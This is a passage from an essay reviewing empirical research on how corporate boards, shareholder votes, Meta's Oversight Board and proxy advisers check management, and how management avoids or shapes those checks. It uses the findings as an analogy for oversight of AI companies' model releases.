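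Li, Liu and Wu (2018), in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that such arrangements are common enough to show up in the statistics. They collected 5,223 American deals from 1995 to 2015 in which the buyer paid at least partly in shares. Among deals that mixed shares and cash, an unusually large number fell just below the 20 percent limit. For example, a buyer whose target was worth 25 percent of its own market value might issue new shares equal to 19 percent of its existing ones and pay the rest in cash. Deals paid entirely in shares, where the buyer could not make this substitution, did not bunch below the limit.

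The buyers that avoided a vote seem to have prepared to avoid one. In the year before the announcement, they issued more shares, paid out less to shareholders and held more cash than similar companies.

Buyers that avoided a shareholder vote on a takeover had returns around the announcement at least 3 percentage points lower than buyers that held one, and they paid premiums at least 12 percent higher. Managers might avoid a vote because it takes time, its result is uncertain and many shareholders understand a complicated takeover less well than they do. If that were the main reason, avoiding a vote should have helped shareholders, or at least not harmed them. These buyers may have differed in other ways, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish cause.

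For firmer evidence, Li and colleagues compared deals paid entirely in shares that fell just above and just below the limit. They found that a required vote raised the buyer's return by 4.3 percentage points. The effect was concentrated in companies with high ownership by institutional investors, which have the staff and the motive to examine a deal. A vote seems to restrain management mainly when management expects the voters to pay attention.

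Rodrigues (2019), a separate study of the NASDAQ rule, also found that companies restructure acquisitions to avoid a vote. In Britain, by contrast, Becht and colleagues found no bunching of deals just below the threshold. A British buyer would have had to get under the threshold on several measures at once, and the regulator could adjust the figures, so offering a better price was easier than avoiding the vote.

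Management might also bypass the board. In the invented example, suppose the strict board still sees 82 releases and refuses 1.8 of them, but instead of withholding the other 18, management releases them without showing them to the board. The refusal rate is still 2.2 percent, but the number of unsafe releases that get through rises from 0.2 to 18.2. An outsider would therefore need to know both how many releases never reached the board and what happened to them.

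### High refusal rates at Meta's Oversight Board

A high refusal rate does not prove that oversight is strong, either. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Users can appeal to the board after Meta rejects their complaint, and Meta can also refer cases. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding.

The Oversight Board overturned Meta in nine of its 12 decisions in 2022, or 75 percent, according to its *2022 Annual Report*. That rate is far higher than at ordinary company boards. But the 12 decisions came from 1,290,942 appeals, so the board overturned Meta in about seven of every million appeals.

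Those 12 decisions came after two rounds of selection. Users appeal when they disagree with Meta, so those of Meta's decisions that nobody minds rarely reach the board. A committee of board members then picks cases that raise difficult and important questions. A corporate board's cases are selected in the opposite way, because management chooses which proposals to submit and wants them all approved.

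Many of the cases the board picked turned out to be plain mistakes by Meta. Meta reviewed its decisions in 50 cases that the board shortlisted in 2022 and judged 32 of them wrong. In one case, Meta had removed an Indian newspaper's post reporting a Taliban announcement about reopening schools for girls. After the board selected the case, Meta admitted an error and restored the post. The board still ruled on the case, and it counts Meta's original decision among the nine it overturned.

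In 2023 the Oversight Board began publishing summary decisions as a separate category. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that a summary decision examines a case in which Meta changed its mind after the board selected it. These decisions raise the overturn rate because Meta has already conceded.

| Year | Appeals | Decisions | Summary decisions among them | Share overturned |
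|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,290,942 | 12 | 0 | 75% |
| 2023 | 398,597 | 53 | 29 | about 90% |
| 2024 | 558,235 | 65 | 31 | not given |

Most of the apparent rise in how often the Oversight Board overturned Meta, from 75 percent in 2022 to 90 percent in 2023, probably came from the new category of summary decisions. If the board overturned Meta in all 29 summary decisions in 2023, it did so in about 19 of the other 24 decisions, or roughly 80 percent, which is close to the 2022 figure. The figures for 2023 come from the board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), and those for 2024 from its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

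The board's choice of cases can't fully explain its high rate. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between social media platforms and users in the EU, accepts disputes that fall within its remit and include enough information. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) found that it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of cases where it could review the content. Users still chose which decisions to contest, and platforms that make huge numbers of quick decisions will make many errors for them to find.

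Meta's reversals after shortlisting look like an anticipation effect, and unusually, the public can see them. Meta may have reversed a decision because it expected to lose, or because it looked at the post carefully for the first time. In either case, the board's attention changed the outcome before it ruled, and the board then counted the reversal as an overturned decision. A safety committee would record the same sort of influence as an approval.

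The overturn rate also covers only individual posts. The board's recommendations on Meta's general rules, which affect far more users, are not binding. By August 2025 the board had made 317, and published information confirmed that Meta had at least partly carried out 107 of them, about a third.

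## Ties to management and the personal cost of dissent

Directors sometimes vote for proposals they think are bad, because they can lose a friendship, a board seat or later work by voting no. When that happens, the refusal rate stays low even though management has not withheld any proposals.

Companies often answer this worry by saying that a board's members are independent, but "independent" has three senses. The legal sense covers only jobs and material business ties. A director can meet that test and still feel indebted to the chair or chief executive who offered them the seat. A director who owes nobody a favor may still fear the consequences of voting no, such as losing the seat or getting no more board invitations.

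An employee on an internal panel such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fails the legal test for independence. An outside member may pass it easily, as Anthropic's trustees seem to because they hold no equity, but passing doesn't settle who chose them or what they would lose by opposing management. Companies disclose a lot about their directors' jobs and shareholdings but very little about the favors they owe or the consequences they fear. The best evidence on these pressures comes from China, where directors' dissents are public.

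### China's disclosure rule

Since 2004, China's stock market regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, has required listed companies to disclose in their annual reports every dissent by an independent director. In December of that year, the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges added a rule that companies must announce how many directors voted for and against each proposal at board meetings on material business, and must name any dissenters and give their reasons.

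Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring*, searched the resulting documents for 2004 to 2019. Counting both no votes and abstentions as dissent, they found 3,494 dissents in 2.8 million votes by independent directors, or about 0.12 percent. Directors may also enter reservations, but companies don't report these separately.

Independent directors must make up at least a third of a Chinese board. Each term lasts three years, and directors must leave after two terms, although the company can hire them again some years later. A director therefore needs the company's goodwill to be reappointed after the first term, but mostly no longer needs it during the second.

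The data are especially useful because they name the directors. If directors at one company dissent often and directors at another never do, the first company may have braver directors or worse proposals. Companies also choose their directors, and managers who expect an objection may withhold a proposal. But when two directors vote differently on the same proposal at the same meeting, the company, managers and plan are the same, so the difference must come from the directors themselves. One may be braver, or may know more about the subject.

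This method can only use proposals on which directors split, a tiny and contentious minority. The disclosure rule probably also affects how directors behave. In their summary of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Khanna and Ma suggest that Chinese boards work harder to settle objections privately because any dissent will become public. They therefore expect China to give a lower bound on how often independent directors dissent.

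### After the appointing chair has left

Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, used Chinese disclosures to study when independent directors dissent. Directors were more likely to dissent once the board chair who had appointed them was gone. Dissent was also concentrated in "endgames", the 60 days before either the chair or the director leaves the board. Endgames make up 4 percent of an independent director's average tenure but contained 27 percent of the dissent. Directors therefore dissented about nine times as often per day in endgames as in the rest of their tenure.

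Even then, directors rarely criticized management openly. Most gave mild, subjective reasons for their votes, so an investor reading those reasons would probably underestimate how serious the disagreement was.

The published 2015 version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, attributes the pattern to reciprocity. Directors feel indebted to the chair for their seats and offer support in return, until either the director or the chair is about to leave and they have little left to exchange.

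The endgame figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A director who has fallen out with the chair might vote no and then resign or be forced out, which would place the dissent in the final 60 days even if gratitude had nothing to do with it. This reverse causation is less of a problem for dissent after the appointing chair has left. But chairs sometimes leave because a company is in difficulty, which could itself produce dissent.

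Between 2004 and 2016, independent directors of Chinese companies were less likely to dissent when the chair held a political position. Chairs in China put most items on the board's agenda, so opposing a proposal usually means opposing the chair, and a chair with political rank is riskier to oppose.

### Directors with a backer of their own

If gratitude to the appointer keeps directors from dissenting, directors who owe their seats to someone else should dissent more. Malenko and colleagues tested this with 10.8 million votes by Chinese directors of all kinds. They looked separately at major related-party transactions, deals between a company and its insiders. Insiders can use these to move money out of the company at other shareholders' expense, which is known as tunneling.

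| Type of director | Dissent on all proposals | Dissent on major related-party deals |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed by the largest shareholder | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Independent | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Appointed by another large shareholder with under 3% | 0.22% | 0.49% |
| Appointed by another large shareholder with 3% or more | 0.37% | 0.96% |

Chinese rules do not count a director as independent if they represent an outside shareholder with more than 1 percent of the shares. The directors in the last row are therefore not legally independent, yet they dissented nearly five times as often as the legally independent directors.

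These directors have a different backer, who has the power to oppose a deal. In China, a shareholder with at least 3 percent of the shares can put proposals to the shareholder meeting. When one of these shareholders' directors dissented on a related-party deal that needed shareholder approval, the company became about 15 percentage points more likely to drop or revise the deal before the meeting, compared with an average rate of 9 percent. Dissent by smaller shareholders' directors had no such effect.

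A change in disclosure rules suggests that much of this influence never reaches a vote. After 2014, companies listed in Shenzhen had to show, next to each proposal, how shareholders with less than 5 percent had voted. Shanghai companies put the same information at the end of the report, where few people would connect it with a particular proposal. The Shenzhen rule gave shareholders just below the 5 percent line a more visible way to object.

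Malenko and colleagues compared boards in the two cities before and after the change. Their estimates imply that one director appointed by a 4 to 5 percent shareholder on a nine-member Shenzhen board lowered the share of related-party deals on the agenda by about 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 6.7 percent. Directors appointed by shareholders just above 5 percent, whom the change didn't help, had no clear effect. The directors' voting at board meetings did not change.

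This is another anticipation effect. Malenko and colleagues conclude that directors shift from voting to shaping the agenda as public dissent becomes more costly.

### Directors voting on the same proposal

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, is the most careful comparison of directors on the same board. They used annual reports for 2004 to 2012 to collect 859 proposals that drew dissent from at least one independent director. These proposals came from about 0.6 percent of board meetings, and 5.9 percent of independent directors dissented at least once. In about two-thirds of cases, only one director dissented.

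The main test covered the 721 proposals on which some independent directors dissented and others voted in favor. On these proposals, 34.1 percent of the directors dissented. The next table shows how the probability of dissent varied with a director's characteristics.

| Characteristic | Change in the probability of dissent |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | 2.8 points lower |
| In a first term instead of a second | about 5 points lower |
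| More positive or neutral press mentions (one standard deviation) | about 4 points higher |
| More seats on other boards (one standard deviation) | 2.5 to 4.1 points higher |

Younger directors have longer careers ahead of them and more reason to build a reputation for diligence, while well-known directors have a reputation to protect. The two effects reinforced each other. Among directors with favorable or neutral press coverage, being ten years older cut the probability of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of 45.6 percent. Age made almost no difference among directors with no seats on other boards.

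The result for first terms is the most direct evidence that directors fear losing their seats. Directors might also dissent more in later terms because time on the board helps them spot problems, but the effect remained when Jiang and colleagues accounted for directors' experience in the industry. Ding and colleagues also found somewhat more dissent in second terms, though their estimate was less precise.

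Sympathy with management also seems to matter. Directors dissented less if they shared a hometown, a former employer, a military unit or university years with the chair, the chief executive or the ultimate owner. Chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely of any profession to dissent. Lawyers were the most likely, with nearly twice the odds of the mixed group of consultants, engineers and retirees. Ma and Khanna found no significant difference for lawyers, accountants or academics, so the result for professions is less certain than the one for terms.

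When Jiang and colleagues compared directors across companies instead of on the same proposal, the effect of a first term on dissent disappeared and even turned slightly positive. They think managers avoid bringing dubious proposals to directors who are ready to object, so second-term directors have less to dissent from. If they are right, the directors most willing to object may look no tougher than their colleagues in a simple count of dissents.

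A director's contacts can also make dissent easier. Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, found that Chinese directors dissented more when they were well connected through shared board memberships. Such directors can check management's figures against what they hear at other companies, and news of how they behave travels further. The link was weaker for independent directors than for others. Fogel, Ma and Morck (2026), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, also treated connections as a source of power. They found that companies with more powerful independent directors made fewer acquisitions that destroyed value and held their chief executives more accountable. These are associations, and prominent directors may prefer to join well-run companies.

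### What dissenters lose and gain

The studies disagree about what happens to directors after they dissent. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to stop serving on any board, and estimated the expected loss at more than 10 percent of annual income. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more new board seats over the next three years than non-dissenting colleagues on the same board.

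Both studies fit the view that dissent damages a director's position at the company where it happens. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 10.7 percent of dissenters left before the end of their term, against 7.1 percent of other directors. Companies reappointed 44.6 percent of dissenters and 55.6 percent of the others. Dissenters with seats on other boards lost those seats at about the same rate as their colleagues, so the departures were not simply due to dissenters tiring of being directors.

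The disagreement is therefore mostly about other companies, and arises partly because the studies measured different things. The 0.15 figure counts new seats but not lost ones. Dissenters lost roughly 0.04 seats each through early departures. If 59 percent of them were in a first term, as in the sample overall, they lost about another 0.06 through the lower rate of reappointment. That leaves a net gain of around 0.05 seats. This estimate is crude because it mixes adjusted and unadjusted figures, but it suggests that the average dissenter's gains and losses roughly balanced.

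An average can also hide very different outcomes for individual directors. Nearly two-thirds of the dissenters had only one board seat, so losing it meant leaving the market unless another company hired them. Less prominent directors were more likely to lose their seat after dissenting, but also more likely to gain one elsewhere. Dissenting was therefore risky for them, and the exits Ma and Khanna found may largely be less prominent directors who lost their seat and didn't gain another.

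The data may also differ. According to Jiang and colleagues, Ma and Khanna relied on joint opinions issued by all of a board's independent directors, which would make it hard to compare one dissenter with a colleague. Ma and Khanna, however, describe their data as covering individual directors.

Other research supports the cost at the director's own company more strongly than the reward elsewhere, so a director considering a no vote is more likely to face the cost than to gain the reward. Fu's (2016) doctoral thesis found that diligent monitors in China were less likely to be reappointed but gained more new seats, much as Jiang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which dissenters were less likely to win a second term and another in which their total number of board seats fell.

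Dissent also offers some legal protection. Chinese company law holds directors responsible for the consequences of a board decision unless there is evidence that they dissented. Among companies that regulators had sanctioned, about 44 percent of independent directors received a personal penalty, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent lowered this to about 31 percent, though the estimate is imprecise. Regulators also tended to treat independent directors on the same board alike as long as at least one had objected. A lone dissenter faces all the consequences of annoying management but shares the protection with colleagues who stayed quiet, so each director has a reason to wait for someone else to object.

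### Seeing a colleague penalized

Directors who are afraid to oppose management's proposals may also come to fear the consequences of approving them. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what independent directors did after regulators punished someone they knew.

In one case, the regulator fined a director 300,000 yuan in March 2013 for negligence at one company. He also sat on the board of a second company, and one of his colleagues on that board was a director of a third company, which had nothing to do with the case. The researchers compared this colleague's votes at the third company, before and after the fine, with those of directors there who had no connection to the fined man. Because they all served at the same company in the same quarter, neither the company's problems nor a general tightening of enforcement could explain a difference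 in their votes.

Directors who had seen a colleague penalized became 0.46 to 0.52 percentage points more likely to dissent. The average rate was 0.27 percent, so their rate of dissent nearly tripled. The effect was still visible five years later, and it was stronger after severe penalties and when the two directors had the same gender or profession. *Penalties for Information Disclosure Violations and Independent Directors' Dissenting Behaviors* (Ding, Kang and Wang, 2025), another study of Chinese boards, also suggests that penalties encourage dissent at companies that share directors.

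Ding and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that frightened directors vote no simply to protect themselves, whether or not the proposal is bad. First, even after seeing a penalty, directors dissented less than 1 percent of the time. Second, companies with at least one director who had seen a penalty were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to receive a regulatory penalty later, compared with a baseline of 1.82 percent. That is a large drop given that these directors dissented in only roughly one more quarter out of every 200 they served, so they were probably also asking more questions or getting proposals changed before the vote.

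The average fine for directors and managers was about $24,000, about twice the $12,100 or so that an independent directorship paid in 2019. After a penalty, directors' total pay fell by an estimated 58 percent and their number of independent directorships by 52 percent.

The risk grew much larger in November 2021, when a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical to pay about 2.46 billion yuan to some 52,000 investors for publishing falsified accounts. The court held five independent directors jointly liable for 5 or 10 percent of the total. The highest liability, 246 million yuan each, was equal to more than 3,000 years of fees at 2019 rates.

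Dozens of independent directors at other listed companies resigned in the weeks that followed. In 2023 the government overhauled the system, generally limiting a person to three listed boards instead of five. Heavier liability makes it riskier to approve a bad proposal, which should encourage dissent, but directors can also avoid the risk by leaving. A company might lose its most careful directors this way, since they have the most to lose. The voting data of Ding and colleagues end in 2019, so they can't show whether the directors who stayed after Kangmei opposed management more often.

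### Co-opted boards in the United States

American boards do not publish their votes, so researchers have to study boards' other actions. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) counted "co-opted" directors, meaning those who joined after the current chief executive took office. They reason that these directors are more likely to be loyal to the chief executive, who had a say in choosing them. In a sample of large, medium-sized and small listed companies from 1996 to 2010, co-opted directors held an average of 47 percent of board seats.

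Boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option weakened the link between performance and dismissal by about two-thirds. These boards also paid chief executives more, without tying pay more closely to results, and their companies invested more in physical assets.

The usual measure, the share of directors who are legally independent, explained little of this. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with stricter oversight, but they held only 35 percent of seats on average. Independent directors who joined afterwards seemed to monitor no better than directors who were not independent.

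Co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays, and good chief executives tend to stay longer. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of co-option that tenure doesn't explain, and got similar results. They also studied a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required boards to have a majority of independent directors. Companies without one had to appoint new directors under the current chief executive, which made their boards both more independent on paper and more co-opted. The results again mostly pointed to weaker oversight, which suggests that co-option itself was at least partly responsible.

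The dismissal measure is rough. Companies often describe forced departures as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* takes a more favorable view of co-option, linking it to more innovation and arguing that managers take more risks when they worry less about losing their jobs. Protection for risk-taking might suit shareholders who want new products, but it seems undesirable in a body whose job is to stop dangerous releases.

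### Fund managers who vote on their clients

Shareholders can depend on management too. Many American companies hire fund managers to run their employees' pension plans, and the same fund managers often cast shareholder votes at those companies. A fund manager who votes against a chief executive's pay plan may worry about losing the pension business.

Gerald Davis and E. Han Kim studied this conflict in *Business Ties and Proxy Voting by Mutual Funds* (2007), after US regulators began requiring mutual funds to publish their votes. Fund managers with more pension business supported management more often, but they voted no differently at client companies than at others. This could mean that the business had no influence on their votes, or that they were lenient with every company because any of them might become a client.

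Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis reached a different result in *Ties That Bind* (2016), using votes from 2003 to 2011. They examined each pairing of fund manager and company, and accounted for proxy advisers' recommendations. Fund managers were more likely to side with management at companies that were also their clients. The effect appeared only for shareholder proposals and was stronger in close votes. Management has little reason to ask for a favor when it is going to win anyway, so an average over thousands of routine votes could easily hide the influence of business ties on the few contested ones.

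### When dissenters are ejected or resign

Vincent Warther's *Board Effectiveness and Board Dissent* (1998) explains unanimous votes with a model in which directors who vote against management risk losing their seats, so they hesitate to object even when they have doubts. The board looks passive, but management can still be wary of it, because a sufficiently bad proposal might turn enough directors against management at once.

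A simplified example shows why such a board could go from unanimity to revolt with little in between. Suppose a five-member committee needs three no votes to stop a proposal, and management removes any dissenter who ends up on the losing side. A member who wants to vote no needs at least two of the other four to do the same. If each of the four has a 30 percent chance of voting no, the chance that at least two will is about 35 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, it is about 82 percent. A member who will dissent only if the odds of winning are better than even votes yes in the first case and no in the second. The others make the same calculation, so all five can vote yes even when most of them have doubts, if nobody mentions those doubts.

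The Chinese evidence supports the model's assumption that dissenters lose their seats more often. But on about two-thirds of the proposals that drew dissent, only one independent director objected, and 92 percent of all the disputed proposals passed anyway. Directors who cared only about keeping their seats would not object alone. Reputation and legal protection probably explain much of this lone dissent, and both depend on the dissent being recorded. On a board whose votes stay secret, a lone dissenter gets neither benefit outside the room, so Warther's prediction of silence is more plausible there.

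Some directors resign in protest instead. American companies must tell investors if a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen examined such disputes in *Boardroom Brawls*. Jiang and colleagues see resignations and dissenting votes as similar because in both, a director confronts management and alerts outside investors to a possible problem.

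Resigning is a greater personal sacrifice than voting against management, but it is less useful in one respect, because the director loses any influence over the next proposal and the company can fill the seat with someone more agreeable. Resignations are also harder to interpret than votes. Some directors appear to leave before bad results come out to protect their own reputations, and a director who cites other commitments may be objecting, avoiding blame or simply busy. Counting only the resignations known to be protests will therefore miss some protests, while counting all resignations will include many departures unrelated to management's plans.

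### Does dissent only mark companies in trouble?

One objection to all this evidence is that directors dissent because their companies are in trouble, and that ties and fears have little to do with it. Jiang and colleagues did find dissent more often at companies that had low profits and were owed large sums by related parties. More than three-quarters of the disputed proposals concerned investments and restructuring, related-party deals, accounting, or appointments and departures, where insiders' interests are most likely to conflict with those of other shareholders.

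The objection that dissent reflects trouble at the company is strong against comparisons between companies. If one company records three dissents in a year and another records none, the first may just have had worse proposals. The objection is much weaker against comparisons of directors on the same board, because trouble at the company affects all of them. It can't easily explain why a first-term director approves a proposal that a second-term colleague opposes. Nor can it explain why directors oppose proposals more often after a regulator fines someone they know for negligence at an unrelated company.

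The events that follow a dissent are harder to interpret. Share prices fell by 2.0 to 2.6 percent around the announcement in Jiang and colleagues' sample, and by about 1 percent in Ma and Khanna's. Banks lent less to the companies afterwards, and regulators sanctioned them more often. Dissent may have revealed hidden problems, but directors may also have dissented because they expected the regulator to act. Jiang and colleagues accept that both probably happened.

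Evidence from South Korea is more encouraging about what dissent achieves. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which companies whose boards had rejected a proposal later manipulated their earnings less and were more likely to replace chief executives who performed badly. A company in trouble might have improved anyway, particularly with a new chief executive, but if a rejection were only a symptom of trouble, one would expect more accounting problems afterwards rather than fewer.

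## Information, agenda control and the force of a vote

A director who owes management nothing and isn't afraid of losing their seat may still fail to stop a bad proposal. Executives may not have told the board what is wrong with it. They may also be free to postpone the vote until they can win it, or to ignore the result.

### Why a strict board may learn less

Boards both advise and monitor the chief executive, and the two jobs can conflict. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled the conflict in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In their model, the chief executive knows things about the company that the directors don't. If she shares them, the directors can give her better advice, but they are also better able to overrule her. She therefore shares information only if the advice is worth more to her than the added risk of losing control.

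This can backfire on a strict board, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chief executive who shares information with her board gains 10 from its good advice but loses 40 if it overrules her. Without her information, the board never overrules her, because it can't tell a good plan from a bad one. If an informed board would overrule her 20 percent of the time, she loses 8 on average by sharing, which is less than she gains, so she shares. If it would overrule her 30 percent of the time, she would lose 12, so she keeps quiet. The stricter board therefore stops no plans, while the milder one stops one in five.

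Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management. Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that the chief executive wants the directors' advice and can withhold information from them without being punished, and that the directors have no other good source of information and can't promise beforehand to be lenient with her.

The result changes if any of these assumptions fails. In the example, an expected penalty of 5 for concealment would be enough to make her share information with the stricter board too. If she had no use for the directors' advice, she would tell even a mild board only what she had to. She could easily feel that way about a body that only checks her work.

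In a later model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), directors can also gather information themselves, for example by working through detailed business data before a meeting. According to the underlying paper, also titled *Biased Boards*, a friendly board is best if the chief executive knows much more than the directors and they can't commit in advance to how they will respond. If she knows only a little more, or if they can commit, a somewhat antagonistic board is better. Commitment also improves communication, because she knows how the directors will respond to what she tells them.

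Other models differ on how executives view strict boards. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* finds that powerful chief executives who nominate their own directors may want more monitoring than shareholders do. *The Monitoring and Advisory Functions of Corporate Boards* (Chen, 2008) is closer to Adams and Ferreira. In its model, boards that advise more also monitor less well. Chen measures advice by counting independent directors who are executives at other companies. In China, chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely independent directors to dissent.

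### What companies disclosed after their boards changed

What executives tell their boards is private, so the best test of these models uses what companies tell the public. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) examines 1,849 American companies before and after a change in stock exchange rules forced some boards, but not others, to become more independent. Coles and colleagues used the same rule change.

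Companies that had to make their boards more independent became more open on average. The opposite would be expected if independent boards were stricter and executives responded by hiding information. Armstrong and colleagues measured openness partly by the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share, which widens when dealers fear that the other side knows more than they do. The part of the gap due to this fear fell by about 6 percent at a typical affected company. Management also published forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the company.

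The exception was companies with entrenched managers, meaning those who owned many shares or had been in charge when most of the independent directors joined. These companies' forecasts became less precise and, to some extent, less frequent. This fits the model's assumption that executives withhold information when they can get away with it, but it fits the rest of the model less well, because directors who joined under the current chief executive should be friendlier, and executives should tell a friendly board more. Armstrong and colleagues found no such exception in their other measures of openness, so the evidence for concealment is weak.

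A company could also publish more while telling its directors less in private. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives, through appointments and existing social ties. This didn't happen where the chief executive also gained social ties to the independent directors. Directors would naturally ask top executives for a second opinion, so closer ties could make the chief executive's account harder to check. But where outsiders had difficulty getting information, closer ties were associated with better operating performance.

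Directors also need time to use the information they receive. Outside directors spend only four to six days a year on a company, according to Knowledge at Wharton's interview with Armstrong and Guay. In *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, Bonini and Lagasio (2022) examined 884 sets of Italian board minutes, which companies had to publish when a decision could affect the share price. They found very little dissent and noted that directors generally received the board papers shortly before the meeting. Some decisions may have been made in discussions outside the meeting, but directors who got the papers late would have been poorly prepared for those too.

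Some boards appoint a lead independent director to deal with the chief executive on behalf of the other independent directors. *Lead Independent Directors and Internal Information Environment* describes a role that includes approving meeting agendas and chairing meetings without executives present. The study hypothesizes that having a lead independent director lowers the barriers between the chief executive and the rest of the board.

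### Advice that management does not control

Shareholders have even less time than directors for each company, and many buy voting advice. The largest proxy adviser, ISS, has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026). Pay plans that ISS opposes get far less support, but investors might have disliked those plans anyway.

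Malenko and Shen (2018) described a way around this problem in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enclosing their 2016 paper. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at a company's pay if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the industry median. ISS recommended a vote against about 25 percent of pay plans just below this cutoff and 10 percent of those just above it. A company in the 49th percentile is otherwise much like one in the 51st, so a sudden difference in votes at the cutoff should be due to ISS.

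Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support for a pay plan by 25 percentage points. The cutoff changed the recommendation for only about 15% of companies, so they in effect divided the drop in average support at the cutoff by 0.15. This implies that average support was nearly 4 points lower just below the cutoff than just above it.

Several checks support the result. The drop in votes disappeared in 2012, when ISS stopped using the rule, and votes on directors showed no drop at the same cutoff. Companies could hardly have controlled which side of the cutoff they fell on, since it depended on the returns of every company in their industry. The method covers only pay votes at companies near the cutoff, but a plain comparison of plans that ISS supported and opposed gave almost the same figure, which suggests that the advice caused most of the gap in support. The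 equivalent gap in 2026 was about 21 points.

A negative recommendation that lowers support by 25 points has a large effect, but it rarely defeats a pay plan. A plan with typical support of about 96 percent would still get about 71 percent. The recommendation decides the result only when support would otherwise be between 50 and 75 percent.

ISS had more influence at companies with many institutional investors that held small stakes or traded often. These investors have little reason to pay for their own research. A 2015 study by Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found that mutual funds varied greatly in how much they relied on ISS. As Malenko and Shen summarize it, larger funds and those that traded less were less responsive to ISS's recommendations.

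Critics fault proxy advisers for applying standard rules to every company and for selling consulting services to companies whose proposals they assess. On the first point, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, in *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, found that advisers opposed pay more often at companies with poor results and high pay, and did not appear to use a single standard. Malenko and Shen take no position on whether ISS's influence is good.

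### The retreat from proxy advisers

Some of the largest users and providers of this advice have begun to pull back. In October 2025 Glass Lewis, the main competitor of ISS, announced plans to stop offering its standard voting recommendations by 2027. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using outside proxy advisers for its votes at American companies.

Large fund managers can probably replace the advice with their own research. Smaller investors may follow management or not vote at all. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) points out that mutual funds have to vote, while voting is optional for institutional managers such as hedge funds and private wealth managers. Only 44 percent of these managers vote on pay, but the shares they vote are worth twice as much as those voted by mutual funds. If good advice becomes harder to buy, the effect may depend heavily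 on what these managers do.

Fewer pay votes failed in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the number was already falling before the retreat began. Separating the effect of less advice from the effect of better pay plans would take several more seasons.

Independent advice is most likely to change the result of a vote when the voters have no research of their own and would otherwise approve the proposal by a modest margin. External evaluators might provide such advice to AI companies' boards. A board can act on its own judgment only if management is required to disclose the relevant facts or the directors can get them elsewhere in time to study them.

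### Close votes that management wins

Management usually decides what goes to a vote, and at the Israeli companies it nearly always gave directors a single option. Management can also influence the result once a proposal is on the agenda. Listokin (2007), in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones*, found evidence of this in 12,917 shareholder votes on management's proposals between 1997 and 2004.

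Listokin focused on proposals that needed a simple majority of the votes cast. Management won 100 of them with between 50 and 53 percent of the vote and lost only 15 with between 47 and 50 percent. Within half a percentage point of the threshold, it won 28 and lost two.

Management's ability to choose popular proposals can't explain this. It fixes the proposal weeks before the meeting, and many votes arrive in the last few days. Management can avoid a proposal that would get 30 percent, but it can't know whether one will get 49.5 or 50.5 percent. Narrow wins and narrow losses should therefore be about equally common. Listokin puts the odds of such a lopsided result arising by chance at less than one in a billion.

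Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022), in *Management (of) Proposals*, found the same pattern in 26,981 proposals from 2003 to 2015, excluding director elections and other mostly routine items. About 3.5 proposals passed narrowly for every one that failed narrowly. To estimate how many narrow defeats to expect, they fitted a smooth curve to the votes that weren't close and extended it across the threshold. About 65 percent of the expected narrow defeats were missing, with a plausible range of 52 to 76 percent.

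Within 10 points of the threshold, Babenko and colleagues count only about 266 more management wins than the curve predicts, or 1 percent of the whole sample. Since 3 percent of all proposals failed, the failure rate might have been about 4 percent if management had lost those votes too. But shareholders were most divided in those votes, and a refusal was most likely.

### Adjournment, lobbying and withdrawal

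To win a close vote, management first has to know that it is close. American companies can see votes as they come in, because the firm that collects most of them usually sends the company a daily report, starting 15 days before the annual meeting. The firm may also say which large investors have yet to vote. Opponents of a proposal generally don't get this information.

Management can postpone a vote it is losing. Jarden Corporation's shareholders met on 28 May 2009 to vote on directors, auditors and a new stock compensation plan. Management completed the other votes but adjourned the one on the plan until 4 June, presumably because the plan lacked support. It then passed by less than 0.3 percent. Such adjournments need shareholders' permission, which management requests as a separate item. Where shareholders had given permission, management's narrow wins outnumbered its narrow losses by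 about 32 to one.

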